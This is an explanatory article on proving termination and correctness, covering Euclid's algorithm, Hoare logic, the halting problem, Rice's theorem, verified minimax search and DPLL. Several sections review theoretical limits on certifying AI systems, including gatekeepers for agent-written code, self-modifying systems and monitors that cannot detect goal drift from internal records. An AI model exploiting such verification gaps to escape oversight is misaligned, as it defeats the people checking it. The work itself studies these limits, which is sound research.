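# Proofs of termination and correctness for learned and search components in AI systems

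## What does it mean to prove that a program stops with the right answer?

A termination proof shows that a computing procedure stops after finitely many steps. A correctness proof shows that whatever the procedure returns fits a precise description of an acceptable result. Both proofs cover every permitted input, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. Computer scientists developed the basic methods for ordinary programs between the late 1940s and the 1970s. These methods are harder to apply to AI systems because a proof must be about something definite, and AI systems combine handwritten code with learned behaviour.

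A proof of correctness must start from a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, because correctness is always relative to one. Manna and Waldinger (1977) point out in *The Logic of Computer Programming* that even a faulty program computes something correctly, though it may not be what the programmer intended. Their running example is the greatest common divisor of two integers. The permitted inputs are pairs of non-negative integers that are not both zero, and the acceptable output is the largest integer that divides both. The pair 0 and 0 is excluded because every integer divides zero, so that pair has no greatest common divisor.

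A program is partially correct if every answer it returns meets the specification. It is totally correct if it also stops with an answer on every permitted input. Partial correctness alone can guarantee very little. A program that loops forever on every input is partially correct for any specification, because it never returns a wrong answer.

### Euclid's algorithm on 48 and 18

Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b, by repeated division. While b is not zero, it divides a by b, then replaces a with b and b with the remainder. When b reaches zero, it returns a. For 48 and 18, the loop runs three times and the algorithm returns 6.

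| Passes completed | a | b | Common divisors of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 18 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |

The last column never changes, and the proof of correctness uses this fact. An invariant is a statement that is true when a loop begins and that every pass through the loop preserves. The invariant here is that the greatest common divisor of a and b equals that of the original inputs. Let a = qb + r, where q is a whole number and r is the remainder. Any number that divides both a and b also divides r, because r = a − qb. Likewise, any number that divides both b and r also divides a. So the old pair (a, b) and the new pair (b, r) have the same common divisors, and each pass preserves the invariant. When the loop ends, b is zero, and the greatest common divisor of a and zero is a, so the program returns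 the right number. The argument does not depend on the choice of 48 and 18.

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare turned this pattern into a rule of logic. He wrote P{Q}R for the claim that if P is true before program Q starts, R is true when Q finishes. If the body of a loop preserves P whenever the loop condition B is true, then P still holds when the loop finishes, and B is false. For Euclid's algorithm, P is the statement about common divisors and B is "b is not zero", and together the two conclusions give the answer. Hoare acknowledged that his rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates, and P{Q}R guarantees R only if Q finishes.

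The column for b, which runs 18, 12, 6, 0, shows why the loop stops. Each new b is the remainder from dividing by the old one, so it is at least one smaller and never negative. Starting from 18, the loop can make at most 18 passes. A quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall for ever is called a ranking function, and finding one proves that a loop stops.

*Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) stated the general method. The decreasing quantity can be a single number or take its values in any well-ordered set, meaning an ordered set with no infinite descending sequence. One example is the set of pairs of non-negative integers, compared by their first entries and, in a tie, by their second. Manna and Waldinger analyse a version of Euclid's algorithm for which these pairs are useful. It works on a pair (x, y) until x is zero. If y is at least as large as x, it subtracts x from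 y, and otherwise it swaps the two. The sum x + y is not a ranking function, because a swap leaves it unchanged. The ordered pair is one, because a subtraction lowers y and leaves x alone, while a swap puts a smaller number in first place. Starting from (6, 3), the pairs are (3, 6), (3, 3), (3, 0) and (0, 3), each lower in the ordering than the one before.

Manna and Waldinger also give a variant that subtracts y from x where the original would swap them. Subtraction preserves the common divisors too, so any answer the variant returns is right. But starting from (48, 18), it reaches (6, 0) and then subtracts 0 from 6 forever, so it never returns the greatest common divisor, 6. An invariant doesn't rule this out, so termination needs its own argument. However, *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1974) extended Hoare's rules so that a single proof could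 establish both termination and correctness.

The two ideas are older than the logic. Wiedijk's *A large routine* traces both to Alan Turing's three-page 1949 paper on a routine that computes the factorial of n (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) by repeated addition. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* rewrites the routine for Why3, a modern program verifier. The annotations require n to be at least zero and the result to be n factorial. For the outer loop, the invariant is that a counter r stays between 0 and n while a second variable holds r factorial, and the ranking function is n − r.

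### A search that may never end

A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Consider a program that tests the odd numbers in order, starting from 1, and returns the first perfect one. The program is partially correct, meaning that any number it returns is the smallest odd perfect number, because it returns a number only after that number has passed the test and every smaller odd number has failed. It stops if and only if an odd perfect number exists. Whether one exists is unknown, and *Strongly Pseudoperfect Numbers* (Wang and Zelinsky, 2026) lists the question among the oldest unsolved problems.

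Running the program will not settle whether it terminates either. Ochem and Rao proved that any odd perfect number exceeds 10^1500, according to the survey of earlier results in *Certified Minimal-Prime Branch Closures for Odd Perfect Numbers* (Mantovanelli, 2026), so the program would have to reject more than 10^1499 candidates before it could succeed. If an odd perfect number does exist, the distance from the current candidate to that number is a ranking function and the program is totally correct. If none exists, the program has no ranking function. We can thus understand every line of a short program without knowing whether it terminates. No general method can decide this for all programs, because the halting problem (does a given program halt on a given input?) is undecidable, as *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) notes.

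A budget is a limit, fixed before the run, on steps, tokens, attempts or time. A search limited to a million candidates must stop, because the number of tests left is a ranking function. But the budget weakens the specification, since a program that originally had to return an odd perfect number may now return "unknown" instead. The program with a budget is totally correct for this weaker specification, but so is one that prints "unknown" immediately. The proof therefore no longer shows that the program is useful, and how often it returns a real answer usually has to be measured.

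An "unknown" result must also be distinguishable from an answer. If Euclid's algorithm is cut off after two passes on 48 and 18, a is 12, which does not divide 18. A program that returned 12 as its answer would terminate but would no longer be partially correct. Hoare considered a similar problem with the limits of real machines, such as storage size or an operating system's time limit. He advised ruling out infinite loops by proof, proving "conditional" correctness for the rest, and relying on the machine to give a warning whenever it abandons a run.

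### Four strengths of guarantee

The proof for Euclid's algorithm holds for every run on every input. For many AI procedures, we can prove only something weaker, but people use the word "guarantee" for both kinds of result.

A program that tosses a fair coin until it lands heads could produce an endless series of tails, so nobody can prove that every run stops, and no fixed number of tosses is certain to be enough. But the chance that the program is still running after n tosses is 1/2^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The program therefore stops with probability one, a property called almost-sure termination.

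Some guarantees hold only in the limit. For example, a program can approximate the square root of 2 by starting with x = 1 and repeatedly replacing x with the average of x and 2/x. The values run 1, 1.5, 1.41667, 1.414216, and they converge to the root, meaning that they get as close to it as anyone likes. None of them equals the root, because each is a fraction and the root cannot be written as one. Convergence alone doesn't determine when to stop, so a stopping rule needs an extra fact. Here, from the second value on, the root always lies between 2/x and x, so the gap between them bounds the error. At 1.414216 the gap is about 0.000004. A program that stops once the gap is below a chosen tolerance will finish on every run, but the specification has again weakened, from "the square root of 2" to "a number within the tolerance".

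The last sort of guarantee comes from sampling. Suppose a tester runs a program on 300 inputs drawn independently from some source, and it gets all of them right. If the program's failure rate on that source were 1% or more, it would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time. The tester can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. This bound applies to the distribution of inputs from that source, so it doesn't guarantee a right answer on any particular input, and it doesn't cover inputs from elsewhere.

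These strengths have no clear order from best to worst, and they can combine. For example, a randomised optimisation method may converge with probability one.

### Where AI systems raise the question

Search procedures are the most familiar case. A route planner or a chess program works through candidates and returns one, and a proof must show that the search ends and that the returned candidate meets the specification. If there are finitely many candidates and the program never examines one twice, the number of unexamined candidates is a ranking function. In many current systems, a trained model chooses which candidates to try first, and the proof must then cover cases where it chooses badly.

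An optimisation algorithm adjusts a set of numbers step by step to make some quantity, such as a prediction error, as small as possible. From here on, "learned optimiser" means an optimisation algorithm whose update rule, which determines each step, came wholly or partly from training. AI safety researchers also use the term for a trained network that itself searches internally for ways to reach a goal, which raises separate concerns about what that goal might be.

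In other systems, a trained network determines when to stop. Some networks apply the same block of computation repeatedly and produce a signal to continue or halt on each pass. A language model similarly generates text piece by piece until it produces an end marker. An agent adds an outer loop in which a program calls a language model, carries out the action it proposes, and calls it again with the result, often until the model signals that the task is finished. Both parts of total correctness are then in doubt, because the model may never send that signal or may send it when the task is not done.

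The proof for Euclid's algorithm relied on a fact about the body of the loop, which is that a remainder is smaller than the divisor. Nobody has a comparable fact about a loop whose body is a large trained network. One response is to check the network's answer instead of reasoning about how the network arrives at it.

### Soundness and completeness of a checker

A checker is a trusted program that accepts or rejects an output. It is sound if it never accepts a wrong output, and complete if it accepts every correct one. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

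Suppose that an untrusted program returns 6 as the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18. A checker that only confirms that 6 divides both numbers is complete but not sound, since it would also accept 3. If the program also supplies two integers, −1 and 3, the checker can also confirm that 48 × (−1) + 18 × 3 = 6. Any common divisor of 48 and 18 must divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 6 and cannot be larger than 6. This checker is sound, and it works regardless of how the program found its answer. The extra integers are a certificate, which is evidence supplied with an answer so that a simpler program can confirm it. Suitable integers exist for every permitted pair of inputs, so every right answer can have a certificate, but the checker will reject a right answer if its certificate is missing or faulty.

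Floyd drew much the same distinction in 1967 for the conditions he used to verify programs, under the names "consistent" and "complete". He required consistency and thought completeness was preferable but not always possible. The same priority makes sense for AI components, because an incomplete checker only rejects some good answers, while an unsound one accepts bad ones. If a trained model tries again until a sound checker accepts its answer, the whole loop is partially correct however poor the model is. Without a budget, the loop stops only if the model eventually produces an answer the checker accepts, and whether it will can be as open a question as whether an odd perfect number exists.

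## Can one method decide for every AI system whether it stops and behaves correctly?

The halting problem is undecidable, which means no method can decide for every program whether it stops. Rice's theorem extends this result to almost everything else a program does. Both results apply to AI systems, because a trained model together with the code that runs it is a program.

### The halting problem

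The argument goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another as its input. Suppose that someone has written a program D that takes any program p and any input x, always stops, and correctly returns either "stops" or "runs forever" for p on x. We can then write another program, G, which takes a program p as its input:

1. G uses D to find out whether p stops when p's input is its own text.
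2. If D returns "stops", G enters an endless loop.
3. If D returns "runs forever", G stops.

Suppose G runs on its own text. If D returns "stops" for this case, G loops forever, so D was wrong. If D returns "runs forever", G stops, so D was wrong again. Therefore D cannot exist. The argument holds however D works, so a large neural network trained to predict termination would fail on a version of G built around it.

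We can still confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. But no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops. If one could, we could build D by running that procedure alongside p, because eventually either p would stop or the procedure would confirm that p never will.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, H. G. Rice extended the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never outputting the word "bad" or computing the greatest common divisor. The result does not cover having fewer than 100 lines of code, because that is a property of the program's text and can be checked by counting the lines.

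Suppose that a tool could decide, for every program, whether it ever outputs "bad". Given any program p and input x, we write a new program r:

1. r runs p on x and discards whatever p outputs.
2. If that run ends, r outputs "bad".

We can write r without running p. If p stops on x, r outputs "bad", and if p runs forever, r never reaches its second step. We could therefore use the tool's verdict on r to decide whether p stops on x, which would solve the halting problem. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied this construction to AI safety, with a harmful action in place of "bad".

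The general proof changes only the second step. Take a program that loops forever without any output, and choose a program q so that exactly one of the two has the property in question. The program r now runs p and then q. It behaves like q if p stops, and like the silent loop otherwise. A tool that decided the property would therefore again decide whether p stops. For the property "computes the greatest common divisor", q can be Euclid's algorithm. So no method can decide for every program whether it computes greatest common divisors, even though a short proof shows that Euclid's algorithm does.

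### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out a single procedure that covers every program, always answers, and is always correct. A tool that may return "unknown" avoids the contradiction, because if D returns "unknown" for G run on its own text, D has made no mistake, whatever G does. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) notes that useful tools work this way and gives the example of the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, and it rejects some safe ones.

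Restricting the class of programs also helps. If a program fixes each loop's number of repetitions before the loop begins, it always stops, and a tool can check for this pattern by reading the code.

The theorems also don't make any single yes-or-no question undecidable. For one program on one input, the right answer is either "stops" or "runs forever", so one of two trivial programs prints it, even if nobody knows which. However, any fixed method of proof will fail on particular programs. For any sound checker, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program, not much longer than the checker, that the checker cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. A sound checker can never accept such a certificate, so the program searches forever and never performs the action. This reasoning proves that the program is safe, assuming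 the checker is sound, so another method of proof can succeed where this checker fails.

The halting problem can arise even for a single AI system. If an agent runs any code in its input with no time limit, deciding which inputs it stops on is as hard as deciding which programs stop. A time limit on each execution removes this difficulty.

### Proven parts and forced halting

Melo, Máximo and colleagues released the preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* in 2024 and published a revised version in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume that developers already have a judge function, an executable specification that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can decide for an arbitrary model whether the judge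 would accept all its outputs. They conclude that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties, using operations that preserve those properties, instead of trying to verify a finished model of unknown structure. They acknowledge that their article restates established theorems and offers no experiments.

This works most easily for halting. Each layer of an ordinary feed-forward network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications. A finite stack of layers also performs a fixed number, so the network stops on every input. There is no comparable set of layers that guarantees acceptable outputs, so for that property Melo and colleagues propose a filter.

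The filter runs the model, then runs the judge on the model's output. If the judge accepts the output, the filter returns it. Otherwise, the filter returns a fallback that the judge is certain to accept. Every returned output therefore meets the specification, however poor the model is. The proof assumes that the model and the judge stop on every input, and that there is a way to produce an acceptable fallback for each input.

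For example, a classifier might return 1.3 as its confidence that an image shows a cat. This cannot be a probability, but clipping it to the range from 0 to 1 makes it valid. Clipping guarantees only the range, so the classifier may still return a high confidence for an image of a dog. Melo and colleagues accept that fallbacks can reduce accuracy, and they regard writing the judge as the main practical difficulty.

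They also warn that a system that runs a halting model in a loop may never halt. A language model is not guaranteed to produce its end marker, so operators cut generation off after a fixed number of tokens. If a developer puts the model inside an agent, each call still ends, but the number of calls may have no limit. The judge's approval of each output also does not establish what a long series of outputs will do together.

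Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that covers the whole execution, or a changing parameter inside the model that eventually forces it into a final state it cannot leave. The counter limits how long the system can run, so the system must terminate. They also propose subtracting a growing time penalty from the system's reward until the penalty outweighs any reward for continuing. This is weaker than they claim, because the penalty makes stopping the best choice but there is no proof that a trained system will make that choice.

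### Does halting make other properties decidable?

Melo and colleagues claim that if halting is decidable for a system, so are its other non-trivial properties, including alignment. This is true if there are finitely many inputs. If inputs have L bits, a tester can run the system on all 2^L of them and apply the judge to each result. Every run stops, so the test stops, and a known time limit for each run also limits the length of the test.

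The problem with exhaustive checking is the time it takes. A 64-bit input, enough for eight characters of plain text, has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, and testing them all at a billion runs per second would take about 585 years. Melo and colleagues call exhaustive checking intractable but point out that common networks behave linearly within separate regions of their input space. A checker can therefore go through the regions instead of the individual inputs, although there may be a great many regions too.

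If inputs can be of any length, no method can decide for every program whether it ever gives a bad output, even if it only has to handle programs that always stop. An appendix in Pérez-Acle's preprint gives an example of a program that takes a number n, simulates a chosen machine for n steps, and outputs 1 if the machine has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program always stops because it simulates only n steps. If 1 counts as a bad output, the program never gives a bad output exactly when the simulated machine never halts. A method that could decide whether such programs ever give a bad output would therefore solve the halting problem.

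For example, suppose a program takes a number n, tests every odd number up to n, and outputs "bad" if any of them is perfect. It is easy to prove that the program always stops, because it tests at most n numbers. Whether it ever outputs "bad" depends on whether an odd perfect number exists, which nobody knows.

The question becomes decidable again if the same time limit applies to every input. If a program reads at most one character per step and always stops within T steps, it reads at most T characters, however long the input is, so only finitely many cases can affect its behaviour. Melo and colleagues' counter provides such a limit, as does a language model's fixed maximum input length combined with a cap on its output. Melo and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for the systems they mainly discuss, but it depends on the fixed limit, and a proof of halting alone would not be enough.

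### Certifying the programs that an agent writes

Four preprints from 2025 and 2026 use similar arguments to derive limits on AI systems. None lists a journal or conference that has accepted it, so their new results call for more caution than the classical theorems they build on.

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI agent writes and decides whether it may run. The programming language can express any computation, and programs have no limit on time or memory. The rules concern only visible behaviour, and every verdict must rest on finite evidence that a checker can confirm. Under these assumptions, the gatekeeper's position depends on the rule:

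| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A forbidden action appears in a finite record of the run, and nothing later can undo it. The rule that the system must answer every request amounts to termination on every input, which finite observation can neither confirm nor refute. A program that has answered a million requests may fail on the next, and a request that is still waiting may be answered one step later.

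Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Of those whose behaviour could be determined, 1.6% were unsafe. A test that covered only the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, but tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Programs that defeat a checker are therefore rare among random ones. This gives a gatekeeper only limited assurance, because an agent does not write code at random, and an adversary can write such programs deliberately.

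The gatekeeper may not need to classify every program, though. It needs a checkable set that includes every program it must admit and excludes every forbidden one. If all the programs it must admit follow a simple, recognisable pattern that guarantees safety, it only needs to check for that pattern.

### Accurate systems that people trust

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, argue that no AI system can have all three properties in their title. They define an accurate system as one that never gives a false answer, though it may abstain. A group of people trusts a system if they assume it is accurate. A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

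Their proof resembles the argument about G. For a given AI system A, they write a program that runs A on the program's own text. If A answers "always stops", the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. An accurate A cannot answer "always stops", because the program would then loop forever. The program therefore stops, and anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove this, but A can never give the correct answer. This version assumes that A is deterministic and always stops, but a longer version needs neither assumption.

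The human's proof assumes that A is accurate, which people may have accepted only because A did well in tests. Without that assumption, they have no proof either. The problem is also built around A, so a successor could solve it, but the same construction would produce a new problem for the successor. Panigrahy and Sharan call their result worst-case and accept that an accurate, trusted system could solve a vast number of interesting problems. The result therefore rules out human-level reasoning only under a definition that allows no exceptions.

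They also weaken the accuracy requirement, so that the system's probabilities of answering "halts" or "does not halt" need only be within 0.25 of the true probabilities. Even then, any such system that always stops will always abstain on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

### Systems that change themselves

A certificate for an AI system may no longer apply after the system modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, represents self-modification as a function that turns each program into its successor. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every starting program, whether the successor has the same safety status. The proof assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on the current program's behaviour, that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor,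 and that a program that never produces output is unsafe, as is its successor. The last assumption suits a rule such as "always give an answer", but not a prohibition such as "never output 'bad'", which a silent program obeys.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, but the theorem doesn't support so broad a conclusion. A system that alternates forever between two different programs, both proved safe, never stops changing, yet a short proof covers its entire future. The theorem also doesn't apply to a system that adopts a new version only after a sound checker has accepted a proof that the version is safe, because none of that system's safe versions has an unsafe successor.

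*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a related result about goals. It applies to any class of systems that includes, for every program, a system that simulates the program and switches to a different goal if the simulation halts. No algorithm can decide for every system in such a class whether it will keep its goal forever. The proof uses Rice's construction, with a change of goal in place of the word "bad". The result does not rule out proofs about particular systems.

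Li and colleagues also identify a limit that does not depend on computing power. If two runs of a system leave identical internal records, but the system has drifted from its goal in only one of them, a monitor that reads only the records must give both runs the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one. In their example, a checker that reads only a paper cannot tell whether a cited work exists, so someone has to search the literature.

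### Real computers are finite

People often object that these results assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with m bits of memory has only 2^m possible states. If a deterministic program receives no further input and runs for more than 2^m steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Running it for that long would therefore show whether it stops.

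The reply is correct, but 2^m grows too quickly for the method to be very useful. A computer with one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 states, whereas Melo and colleagues recommend limiting systems to a checking effort of around 2^80 steps. Even 2^80 steps would take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second, or two weeks at 10^18 steps per second.

Pérez-Acle considers checkers that must decide whether a program performs a forbidden action within T steps. For any such checker, a short program can run the checker on the program's own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker answers early enough for the program to do this within T steps, the answer is wrong. Any checker that is always right must therefore spend time roughly proportional to T on some programs, under standard assumptions about how efficiently one program can simulate another. For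 programs with m bits of memory, this means on the order of 2^m steps in the worst case. The checker also needs at least nearly as much memory as the programs it checks.

Gumbau Mezquita objects to Melo and colleagues on different grounds. He accepts that safety is decidable for any one finite machine, but argues that a general AI system needs a guarantee across all finite machines. Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 shows that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true of all finite structures. The objection applies only if a certificate must cover hardware of every size. On a fixed computer, even a program that rewrites itself stays within that computer's 2^m states.

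Trakhtenbrot's theorem is also about methods that must work for all statements, so a proof of one particular statement can still cover every size at once. Testing Euclid's algorithm on every pair of 64-bit numbers would take about 3.4 × 10^38 runs. A proof using the invariant and the ranking function covers all those pairs, and all larger ones, in a few lines.

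## What does a machine-checked proof of a search procedure establish?

A machine-checked proof of a search procedure establishes only that a specific piece of code meets a specific specification. Its value depends on what the specification requires and how much of the running system the proof covers. A program checks the proof because game-playing and planning programs have many cases, and someone checking them all by hand is likely to miss one. For a simpler procedure such as Euclid's algorithm, a person can check the proof in a few minutes.

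### How the tools handle loops and recursion

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes the specification beside the code as preconditions, which must hold when a procedure starts, and postconditions, which must hold when it returns. Dafny turns these into logical statements and passes them to an automatic prover. If the prover cannot prove a statement, the programmer has to correct the code or supply intermediate steps.

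For a loop, the programmer also supplies an invariant, which Dafny checks. For a recursive call, Dafny checks that the preconditions hold at the call and then assumes the postconditions. To avoid circular reasoning about the procedure being proved, Dafny also requires a ranking function for the recursive calls, which makes the proof an induction where each case relies only on smaller cases.

A depth-limited search looks a fixed number of moves ahead, and its ranking function is the remaining depth. Each recursive call searches from the next position with the depth reduced by one, and a call at depth 0 returns without recursing. The loop over legal moves ends because there are finitely many.

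Proof assistants such as Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) also require a termination argument for recursive programs, but the user builds the proof with the tool's help, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of verified software, mainly covers tools of this kind and so largely leaves out Dafny. A Dafny proof depends on more trusted software, including the automatic prover, but the user usually writes less of it.

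### Minimax, pruning and cached results

Minimax is the standard search method for two-player games such as chess. One player, the maximiser, wants a high value and the other, the minimiser, wants a low one. The possible positions form a tree, with an edge for each legal move. A position's value is the highest of its children's values if the maximiser is to move, and the lowest if the minimiser is. Most game trees are too large to search completely, so programs stop at a chosen depth and use an estimated value for each position there.

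Alpha-beta pruning skips moves that cannot affect the result. Suppose the maximiser already has a move worth 3 and is considering another. If one of the minimiser's replies to this second move leads to a value of 2, the program can ignore the other replies, since the second move is worth at most 2. The search keeps a window (α, β) and needs exact values only inside it. A result at or below α need only be an upper bound on the true value, and a result at or above β need only be a lower bound.

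Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so a transposition table stores the value found for each position, the depth of the search that produced it, and a flag that marks the value as exact, a lower bound or an upper bound. A later search that reaches the position can reuse the entry if the stored depth is at least the depth now required.

Correctness is easy to define for a depth-limited search without a transposition table. The search must return the minimax value of the tree cut off at the chosen depth, or a suitable bound if that value lies outside the window. With a table, a search with two moves left to examine may reuse a value from a four-move search, which may itself have reused values from even deeper searches. The result is then the value of a tree of uneven depth that no single search has explored. The "exact" flag doesn't help, because the table doesn't record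 which tree the value is exact for.

Nipkow and colleagues had already verified a search with a transposition table in Isabelle, but their search had no depth limit. All its cached values refer to the full game tree, so the table never mixes values from searches to different depths.

### The witness criterion

Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2025), in *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms*, define a result as correct if there is a tree that justifies it. They call this tree a witness, and it must meet four conditions:

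1. The witness is part of the full game tree below the position.
2. It contains every position down to the required depth.
3. For each position, it includes either all the children or none.
4. The returned value is an acceptable alpha-beta result for the witness.

For the last condition, let e be the minimax value of the witness and x the returned value. The value x is acceptable if e ≤ x ≤ α, if α < e = x < β, or if β ≤ x ≤ e. Without the third condition, a witness could omit an opponent's best reply below the required depth and so justify a value that no real search would produce.

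Every table entry must also have a witness that is complete to the depth recorded in the entry. The proof allows the table to change arbitrarily during the search as long as every entry still has such a witness, so it covers programs that overwrite old entries to save space.

More than one answer can meet the criterion. If two witnesses have different values, either value may be correct, and the table's contents can affect which one the search returns. A search that never read its table would also meet the criterion, so the proof does not show that the table saves any work.

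### One proof and one counterexample

Wesselink and colleagues applied the criterion to two published algorithms. Both use negamax, a form of minimax that reverses the sign of the value at each move so that the same code handles both players' moves.

The variant on Wikipedia uses a cached value only if it settles the current call, which means the value is exact, a lower bound of at least β, or an upper bound of at most α. Otherwise, the program searches the position again. Wesselink and colleagues proved this variant correct in Dafny. The preconditions are that α is less than β, that the players alternate, and that every table entry has a witness. The postconditions are that the result has a witness and that every table entry still has one. The main loop invariant is that some witness justifies the best value among the moves examined so far.

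The proof is about 850 lines of Dafny and verifies in about 4 seconds, but it was harder to write than that time suggests. The statements about witnesses nest "for every" and "there exists" several levels deep, and the prover often ran out of time or memory until the authors split the proof into separate lemmas.

The other variant comes from a 1986 review by T. A. Marsland, and Wesselink and colleagues removed its special handling of best moves. It uses cached bounds to narrow the search window, so a cached lower bound can raise α. Dafny could not prove the postcondition for returned values above the original α but no higher than the raised one. A failed proof does not show that a program is wrong, but Wesselink and colleagues used this one to work out where to look, and they built a counterexample by hand.

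In the counterexample, the maximiser is to move at position v, with window (0, 5) and depth 2. The table already holds a lower bound of 3 for v, from a search of depth 4. The maximiser can move to b or e. At b, the minimiser can reply with c, which is worth 0 at this depth. At e, the minimiser can reply with f, worth 2, or g, worth 1. Marsland's variant proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the cached bound for v and raises α from 0 to 3.
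2. It searches b, reaches c, and returns 0 for b.
3. It searches e and finds that f is worth 2. This is below 3, so it skips g and returns 2 for e.
4. It takes the larger of 0 and 2, and returns 2 for v.

The cutoff at e is the faulty step. In ordinary alpha-beta search, α would be 3 because the maximiser had another move worth 3 in the same search. The value of e would then not matter, since v would be worth at least 3 anyway. Here the 3 comes from a deeper search, and no move in the current search is worth that much. The search returns 2 for v, although 2 is only an upper bound on e.

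Only two trees meet the first three conditions for a witness. The tree cut off at depth 2 has the value 1, and the full tree, which continues beyond c, has the value 4, so neither justifies 2. Given the same input, the Wikipedia variant ignores the cached bound because 3 is less than β. It then examines g and returns 1.

The example assumes an existing table entry, so Wesselink and colleagues extended it to a complete run that starts with an empty table. A search of depth 6 reaches v twice. The first visit, with depth 4 and window (0, 2), stores the lower bound of 3. The second visit has depth 2 and window (0, 5). The complete search also returns 2, and again no witness justifies that value.

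Marsland's variant differs from the Wikipedia one in other ways, so the authors added these changes to the Wikipedia variant separately. They could still prove each version correct, although one needed a different order for the cases that assign flags. The failure therefore comes from using cached bounds to narrow the window.

Wesselink and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies in Marsland's algorithm or in their criterion, and they hope to find a looser criterion that describes what the algorithm does. They do not conclude that the algorithm is wrong for practical use. One argument against it doesn't depend on witnesses, because the search returns 2 even though the minimiser can hold e to 1 within the searched depth. But the counterexample doesn't show how often this happens in real games or whether it leads to worse moves.

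### What the minimax proof assumes

The proof assumes that the game tree has no cycles. Wesselink and colleagues justify this by pointing to the repetition rules in games such as chess and draughts, which prevent endless play. The correctness proof needs this assumption because its witnesses are finite trees. The search would terminate even if positions could repeat, since the remaining depth would still fall.

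The proof also takes the evaluation of each position as given. If the evaluation rates a lost position as winning, the search can return a badly misleading value and still meet its specification. The proof therefore does not establish how well the program plays, whether the evaluation is handwritten or learned.

The verified procedure also differs from a complete game engine. It returns a value rather than a move, and its table stores no best moves, which engines often use to decide what to search first. The table also identifies a position by its evaluation, the player to move and everything below it in the tree. Many engines use a short numerical code instead, and two different positions can have the same code. A proof for such an engine would have to rule out or allow for these collisions. The authors also published Python versions of their algorithms, which they tested on random inputs,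 but the Dafny proofs do not cover the Python code.

### When a search undoes its own work

Remaining depth is a simple measure because it never rises along a line of play. A measure is harder to find for a program that guesses, follows the consequences and then undoes the guess.

A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can be true or false, and either finds values that make the formula true or reports that none exist. The formula consists of clauses that must all be true, such as "x₁ is false or x₂ is true". The classic method, DPLL (Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland), guesses a value for one variable and works out which other values the clauses then force. If a clause becomes false, the solver undoes everything back to the latest guess and reverses that guess, which now counts as forced. If a clause is false and no guesses remain to reverse, the formula has no solution.

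Backtracking in DPLL raises the number of unassigned variables, so that number cannot serve as a ranking function. Dijkstra and Ahrens (2026), in *Verification of a DPLL Transition System in Rocq*, use a list as their main measure instead. For a formula with t variables, the first entry is t minus the number of values forced before any guess. The second is t minus the number forced between the first and second guesses, and so on. Unused places contain t. The lower of two lists is the one with the smaller entry at the first place where they differ. If the lists are the same, the number of unassigned variables decides.

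Their example requires x₁ to be true, and also requires x₂ to be both true and false whenever x₁ is true. It has no solution, and the solver can discover this in four steps:

| Step | Current values | List | Variables without a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 2, 2 | 2 |
| Guess that x₁ is true | x₁ true (guess) | 2, 2 | 1 |
| Follow the clause that forces x₂ | x₁ true (guess), x₂ true | 2, 1 | 0 |
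| Backtrack | x₁ false | 1, 2 | 1 |
| Report failure | None | Lowest by definition | None |

Backtracking raises the number of variables without a value from 0 to 1, but it lowers the first entry in the list from 2 to 1. In general, backtracking lowers an earlier entry in the list because it turns a guess there into a forced value.

The Rocq proof shows that every permitted step lowers the measure, so the search always stops, no matter which variables it guesses. It also shows that the search reports failure only if the formula has no solution, and otherwise ends with values that make the formula true. Dijkstra and Ahrens can therefore derive a correct, terminating solver from any strategy that takes only permitted steps and stops only when none remain.

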